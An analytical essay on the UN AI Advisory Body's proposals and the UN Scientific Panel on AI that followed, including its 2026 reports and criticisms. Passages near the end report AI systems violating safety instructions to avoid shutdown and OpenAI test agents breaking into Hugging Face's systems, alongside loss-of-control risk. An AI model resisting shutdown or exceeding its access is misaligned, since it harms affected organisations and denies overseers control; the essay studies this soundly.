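According to the members, the principle that AI governance should rest on the UN Charter and human rights law had the strongest support, across governments, companies, academics and civil society. Respondents also wanted clearer plans for carrying out the principles and more attention to the data used to train AI. The members responded to the second request with a separate recommendation on data.

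The members' account of monitoring, verification and enforcement is less satisfactory. They reported that some respondents wanted a new entity with "muscle and teeth". They also wrote that, according to the feedback, nobody had yet made the case for these functions, which would first need treaty obligations. They did not say how many respondents, or which governments, took each view. Readers therefore cannot tell whether most respondents opposed these functions or whether the members gave more weight to the governments that would have to pay for them.

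The point about treaties is valid but incomplete. Inspectors need an obligation against which to check compliance, but the members did not propose that governments start negotiating a general AI treaty, so the functions that depended on one could not proceed.

### What became of Functions 2 to 7

The first of the seven recommendations, a scientific panel, came from Function 1. The table shows what happened to the others.

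| Interim report | Final report |
|---|---|
| Function 2: make countries' rules work together | Recommendation 2: a policy dialogue at the UN twice a year |
| Function 3: standards and safety | Recommendation 3: an exchange to register standards, debate them and find gaps |
| Functions 4 and 5: help countries to develop and use AI, and share resources | Recommendations 4 to 6: a network of training and computing centres, a global fund and a framework for training data |
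| Function 6: incidents and emergencies | Voluntary sharing of serious incidents in the policy dialogue |
| Function 7: compliance and accountability | No body for now; possible work for a later agency |

Recommendation 7 was to create an AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the other recommendations. The office would also advise the Secretary-General and coordinate the UN's own work on AI.

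Function 2 lost its most ambitious part, a global framework for the UN to endorse. The members now wanted governments to compare their policies, with companies and civil society joining part of each session. Function 3 became a clearing house for AI standards, as the members saw no reason for the UN to write more. By their count, the main international standards bodies had published 117 AI standards by June 2024, up from three in 2018, and many of these used words such as "fairness" without an agreed definition.

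The advisory body was bolder about sharing benefits. It estimated that closing the worst gaps in skills, computing power and data would take $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated services, and called for a fund to raise it. Even the upper figure was less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023. But the existing SDG fund it described had received only $83,155 from the private sector since 2017, which gives little reason to expect companies to pay much voluntarily. The framework for training data would consist of model contracts and shared principles and create no new legal rights.

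The members also dealt with two of Kaye's complaints. They named the UN human rights office as a participant in several proposals. They listed competition law as a possible subject for workshops but left its enforcement to national and regional authorities.

### The agency they did not recommend

The members were free to propose an international AI agency but decided against recommending one "currently". They explained that the consultation had not produced a case for an agency with enforcement powers and that member states had little willingness to pay for one.

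They also found the IAEA a poor model, since AI used as a weapon, unlike a nuclear weapon, may be cheap to build and easy to hide. But they did not rule out an agency, and suggested that governments might reconsider if developers seemed likely to build systems that nobody could control, if systems appeared that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, or if AI showed signs of "superintelligence". An agency could then set safety standards, investigate incidents, verify compliance and coordinate emergency responses.

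This plan has a timing problem, which the members partly recognised. They wrote that a response might come too late if the world waited for a threat to emerge, and proposed that the scientific panel keep watch. However, the members had allowed three years or more for setting up the hardest functions, so if governments began only after a warning sign appeared, they could go that long without the institution they had decided they needed. The members also did not say who would judge whether a threshold had been crossed.

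### What exists in late 2026

Heads of state and government adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus on 22 September 2024, three days after the final report came out. Diplomats had been negotiating the text for months, so any influence the Advisory Body had on it must have come mostly from its earlier work. In the Compact, governments agreed to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which correspond to the report's first two recommendations.

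The General Assembly set the terms for both in August 2025, and the Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. It meets once a year, though the members had wanted it to meet twice. In its April 2026 input to the preparations, the OECD treated interoperability between countries' approaches as part of the Dialogue's purpose, so the goal that Derechos Digitales had wanted to delete remained.

The other recommendations have had mixed results. The closest equivalent to the AI office is the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which replaced the technology envoy's office in January 2025 and covers digital technology in general. The ITU and two other standards bodies opened a shared database of AI standards in 2025, which partly fulfils Recommendation 3. In the Compact, governments asked the Secretary-General to suggest voluntary ways to fund AI training and resources in poorer countries,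 rather than creating the global fund. They also referred data governance to a working group of a UN commission.

Neither the Compact nor the 2025 resolution gave any UN body the job of collecting reports of AI incidents or coordinating the response to an AI emergency. If an AI system attacked a country's power grid, the government could describe the attack at the next Dialogue, but that might be many months away.

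## The proposal for regular scientific assessment, and the UN panel that followed

Governments have put Function 1, regular scientific assessment of AI, into practice more fully than any other part of the interim report. In a scientific assessment, experts review what researchers know about a subject to inform governments, not to instruct them. The Advisory Body proposed regular assessments of AI in December 2023, and a UN panel of 40 experts published its first in July 2026. The panel is slower and has narrower powers than the one the Advisory Body first had in mind.

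### What Function 1 proposed

In paragraphs 59 to 61 of the interim report, the UN AI Advisory Body called for an independent, expert-led process resembling the IPCC. About every six months, the experts would tell policymakers where AI was heading. They would arrange with companies for access to information and produce risk assessments that all countries could share. An observatory would coordinate research on AI's effects on society.

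Table 1 of the interim report divides the work into three subfunctions:

- Scientific assessment is a "public review" of AI policies, at least every six months.
- Horizon scanning is a report on risks that cross borders.
- Risk classification is a rating of AI models, from "untenable" to "low to no risks".

The first definition does not fit its name. The paragraphs describe experts studying a technology, while the table describes them reviewing what governments do about it. A government might welcome a summary of research on children and chatbots but object to a panel grading its laws on the subject. The mismatch may just result from hurried drafting, but it left the most important subfunction unclear.

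Risk classification is closer to regulation than to summarising research, although the members listed it under "research and analysis". The IPCC, which summarises climate research, does not rate individual power stations. If a UN panel called a particular model "untenable", governments would come under pressure to ban it, and the developer would want to know which tests the panel had used and how to appeal, questions that a panel that only reads published studies could not answer.

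### How far the IPCC comparison holds

In the IPCC, scientists assess the research and write the reports. Governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A full cycle takes six to seven years, according to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) by Tony Oweke, a former negotiator on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

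That is far too slow for AI. A cycle that began when OpenAI released ChatGPT, in November 2022, would end in late 2028 at the earliest. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) (the Scientific Panel), the UN body that came out of the proposal, cites a study that found that the length of software tasks leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, it would grow more than a thousandfold in six years. At these rates, it would grow three- to eightfold between annual reports. The six-month interval in the interim report suits the technology better, but it leaves little time for outside experts to check the drafts.

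Evidence is also harder to get for AI than for climate. Climate scientists mostly work from measurements that other scientists can inspect, but the companies that build the most capable AI systems hold much of what is known about them. The Scientific Panel found that these companies largely design their own safety evaluations, and that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. The Advisory Body had anticipated this problem and asked for arrangements with companies, but it did not explain why a company would agree to them.

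AI forecasts are also harder to combine than climate forecasts, because climate models share the same basic physics and no comparable theory exists for AI's effect on employment or for the chance that people lose control of an AI system. A panel can still describe a disagreement usefully. In its first report, the Scientific Panel compared a finding that employment had fallen by roughly 15%, in relative terms, among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI with Danish data that showed almost no effect on jobs or wages. It took the contrast as evidence that a country's institutions matter, which is more useful to a labour minister than an average of the two results would be.

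A government that has approved a summary line by line cannot easily dismiss it afterwards. But this kind of approval takes time, and Oweke notes that it has become harder for the IPCC as climate change has become more political. In an assessment of AI, governments could also use the approval process to soften findings about their own companies or surveillance.

### Whether a panel is worth having

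The Scientific Panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable AI models. In its final report, the UN AI Advisory Body argued that countries could assess AI most efficiently by pooling the work globally, and that confusion about AI helps large companies at the expense of policymakers and the public. Without a shared assessment, a ministry in a country with no AI laboratory would have to rely on AI companies' claims or on studies of other countries.

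The panel could answer the objection about speed by publishing drafts quickly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that each of the panel's working groups publish a report and then an update six months later, with ad hoc reports on urgent subjects. Each group would release its reports as preliminary drafts as soon as it had approved them. Some would contain mistakes that a longer review would have caught, but readers would know they were drafts.

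Whatever the timetable, experts can ask a company for its internal test results, but only a government can compel it to hand them over. Better evidence might also change little, because countries can agree about what AI does and still want different rules. I think there is still a modest case for a panel, because a shared assessment makes some disagreements about facts less likely and costs little compared with an agency.

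### What the final report changed

The Advisory Body itself moved away from the IPCC in September 2024. The members named it as a precedent, along with the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation and an independent intergovernmental body on biodiversity, but wrote that nobody should copy any of these directly. Recommendation 1 was for a panel of 30 to 50 experts, serving voluntarily and in a personal capacity for an initial three to five years. They would produce three kinds of document:

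- an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties
- quarterly digests on areas where AI could help to achieve the SDGs
- ad hoc reports on emerging issues, especially new risks and gaps in governance

Only the digests, which covered benefits, would have come out more than once a year on a fixed schedule. The panel would have issued warnings about new risks only when it decided they were needed.

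The members dropped Function 1's six-monthly assessment, regular review of AI policies, rating of models and observatory. They still hoped that companies would share information, but no longer proposed arrangements for access. They gave no reasons for these changes in their account of the panel. Dropping the ratings made the proposal easier for governments to accept. It also made the proposal more coherent, since the panel would not necessarily do its own research.

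### How governments set up the Scientific Panel

Governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel, then took eleven months to settle its terms. The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), covers both the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The panel must synthesise and analyse existing research in one annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report, and in thematic briefs when its members see a need. It may not cover military uses of AI.

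According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The richer countries largely prevailed. Member states can nominate candidates and hear from the co-chairs up to twice a year, but they do not approve the reports.

The panel's membership rules are stricter than the Advisory Body's were. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and keep the disclosures up to date, although the resolution does not require anyone to publish them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve.

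More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026) reported that the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates. Guterres then recommended a list of 40.

On 12 February 2026, after the United States asked for a recorded vote, the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee, citing a possible conflict of interest.

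This body cannot make rules or even recommend them, so the American complaint that the UN was trying to regulate AI does not apply to it. But the vote does show the benefit of not requiring governments to approve reports. Under the IPCC's procedure, the United States could have held up every summary. The drawback is that the United States can more easily ignore reports it had no part in approving, and most of the leading AI companies are American.

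The table compares the Scientific Panel with the two proposals.

| Feature | Interim report (2023) | Final report (2024) | Scientific Panel (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assessment | About every six months | Annual | Annual |
| Other reports | Horizon scanning for cross-border risks | Quarterly digests and ad hoc reports | Thematic briefs when needed |
| Information from companies | Arrangements for access | Voluntary sharing | No right of access |
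| Rating of AI models | Yes | No | No |
| Effects on society | Observatory | Studies of fields such as health and education | Part of the annual report |
| Approval by governments | Not specified | Independent findings | None |

The Advisory Body had expected each part of Function 1 to take 6 to 12 months to set up. The Scientific Panel first met on 3 March 2026, a little over six months after the resolution but more than two years after the interim report. The estimate was about right for the administrative work but did not include the time needed for diplomacy.

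### The first report and the first brief

At that meeting the members elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. It planned to consult outside experts more widely afterwards, whereas the IPCC has its drafts reviewed before publication.

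The report covers seven areas, from the economy to child safety. It centers on what the members call an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act, but by the time it is clear, it may be too late. Some of the most useful findings concern people whom AI companies tend to overlook. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, for example, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The members also listed questions they could not yet answer, including whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies and whether existing governance measures work. A planned brief on the second question would restore a small part of the policy review in the 2023 table.

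In mid-2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The Scientific Panel published a thematic brief about the break-in on 21 September, less than three months after its first report. An annual report would not have covered it until 2027. In July, panel members had cited laboratory tests in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and the break-in gave them a case from outside the laboratory.

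The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that stopping these agents did not show that people could control more capable ones. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* explains that the panel reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, without recommending any. The panel drew its evidence from disclosures by both companies and an investigation by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. So the panel can study a recent incident in detail, but only if the companies involved publish enough about it.

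### What critics have said

Oweke argues that the Scientific Panel needs enough government involvement to be politically legitimate, but not so much that it damages the panel's scientific credibility. A plenary of governments sets the IPCC's rules of procedure. Governments could not agree on comparable rules for the Scientific Panel and left them out of the resolution. At the February vote, the United Kingdom asked the panel's members to agree and publish their own rules, including how they would handle differences of opinion. This seems to me the most useful of the criticisms, because the problem would take little effort to fix and published rules would help readers judge every later report.

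The panel's independence is another difficulty. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. He also writes that governments did not want to give the secretariat to the UN's digital office and preferred to draw on several UN agencies. But the head of the digital office, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the secretariat, and nine of the 21 support staff named in the preliminary report, including Gill, work in that office. The editors answer to the panel's members on content, though, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

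Other critics object to how the members describe AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compared their definition with earlier ones, including the OECD's from 2019, which described AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives". The Scientific Panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither objectives nor the people who set them. Salvaggio fears that laws based on this wording would overlook the developers. The criticism of the definition is fair, although the OECD itself removed "human-defined" in 2023. The criticism is less fair to the report as a whole, because the members write there that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

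Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) made a related complaint about the September brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. Virginia Dignum had been a member of the Advisory Body. The three argued that the brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical fault in the model and gives too little weight to legal liability. The panel's press release calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson, but it describes the agents' goals as the graver concern. The panel's members may not prescribe policy, so they could not have called for stricter liability. But they chose which incident to study and which explanation to emphasise, and the rule against recommendations does not make those choices neutral.

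### Overlap with the International AI Safety Report

Before the Scientific Panel was created, the British government had commissioned an international group, chaired by Bengio, to write a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. An interim version appeared in 2024 and the full International AI Safety Report in January 2025, according to the UK science and technology department's page *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Another edition followed in 2026.

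The Scientific Panel has a wider scope than the International AI Safety Report, which concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI. The Panel also covers benefits, languages, farming and children's rights, and the General Assembly appointed its members. These differences are a better answer to the charge of duplication than the one in the Panel's FAQ. The FAQ contrasts the Panel's continuing work with "one-off reports", but the International AI Safety Report has had several editions.

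The two efforts overlap considerably on safety. Bengio leads both, and the Scientific Panel cites the International AI Safety Report for the evidence dilemma and for its finding that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Their agreement on such points is therefore not independent confirmation. The Advisory Body had advised the future panel to build on the British-commissioned work, which is sensible as long as the panel also checks it.

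### How much the panel owes to the Advisory Body

UN officials credit the Advisory Body for the Scientific Panel. Minkara, writing for the UN Information Center in Washington, calls the panel "the direct product" of the Advisory Body's recommendation. The UN has an interest in this account, but the panel's design supports it. Governments decided on 40 members serving three-year terms, within the ranges the Advisory Body had suggested. Like the Advisory Body, they declined to copy the IPCC.

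The members of the Scientific Panel also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with their report, repeating the Advisory Body's apparent use of "unilateral" to mean "unanimous". None of the panel's 40 members had sat on the Advisory Body, but Gill's office supported both, so the phrase probably came through the UN staff. This small clue is better evidence of continuity in the secretariat than of influence on governments.

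A panel might well have been created even without the Advisory Body. Guterres had named the IPCC as a possible model in July 2023, three months before he appointed the Body, and the British-commissioned International AI Safety Report soon showed that experts from many countries could assess AI together. But diplomats would have had no detailed UN proposal for a faster alternative to the IPCC, and developing countries might have had more success in arguing for a formal link to governments. Governments might also have settled for the International AI Safety Report instead of creating a panel, and the General Assembly would then have had no say in who wrote it.
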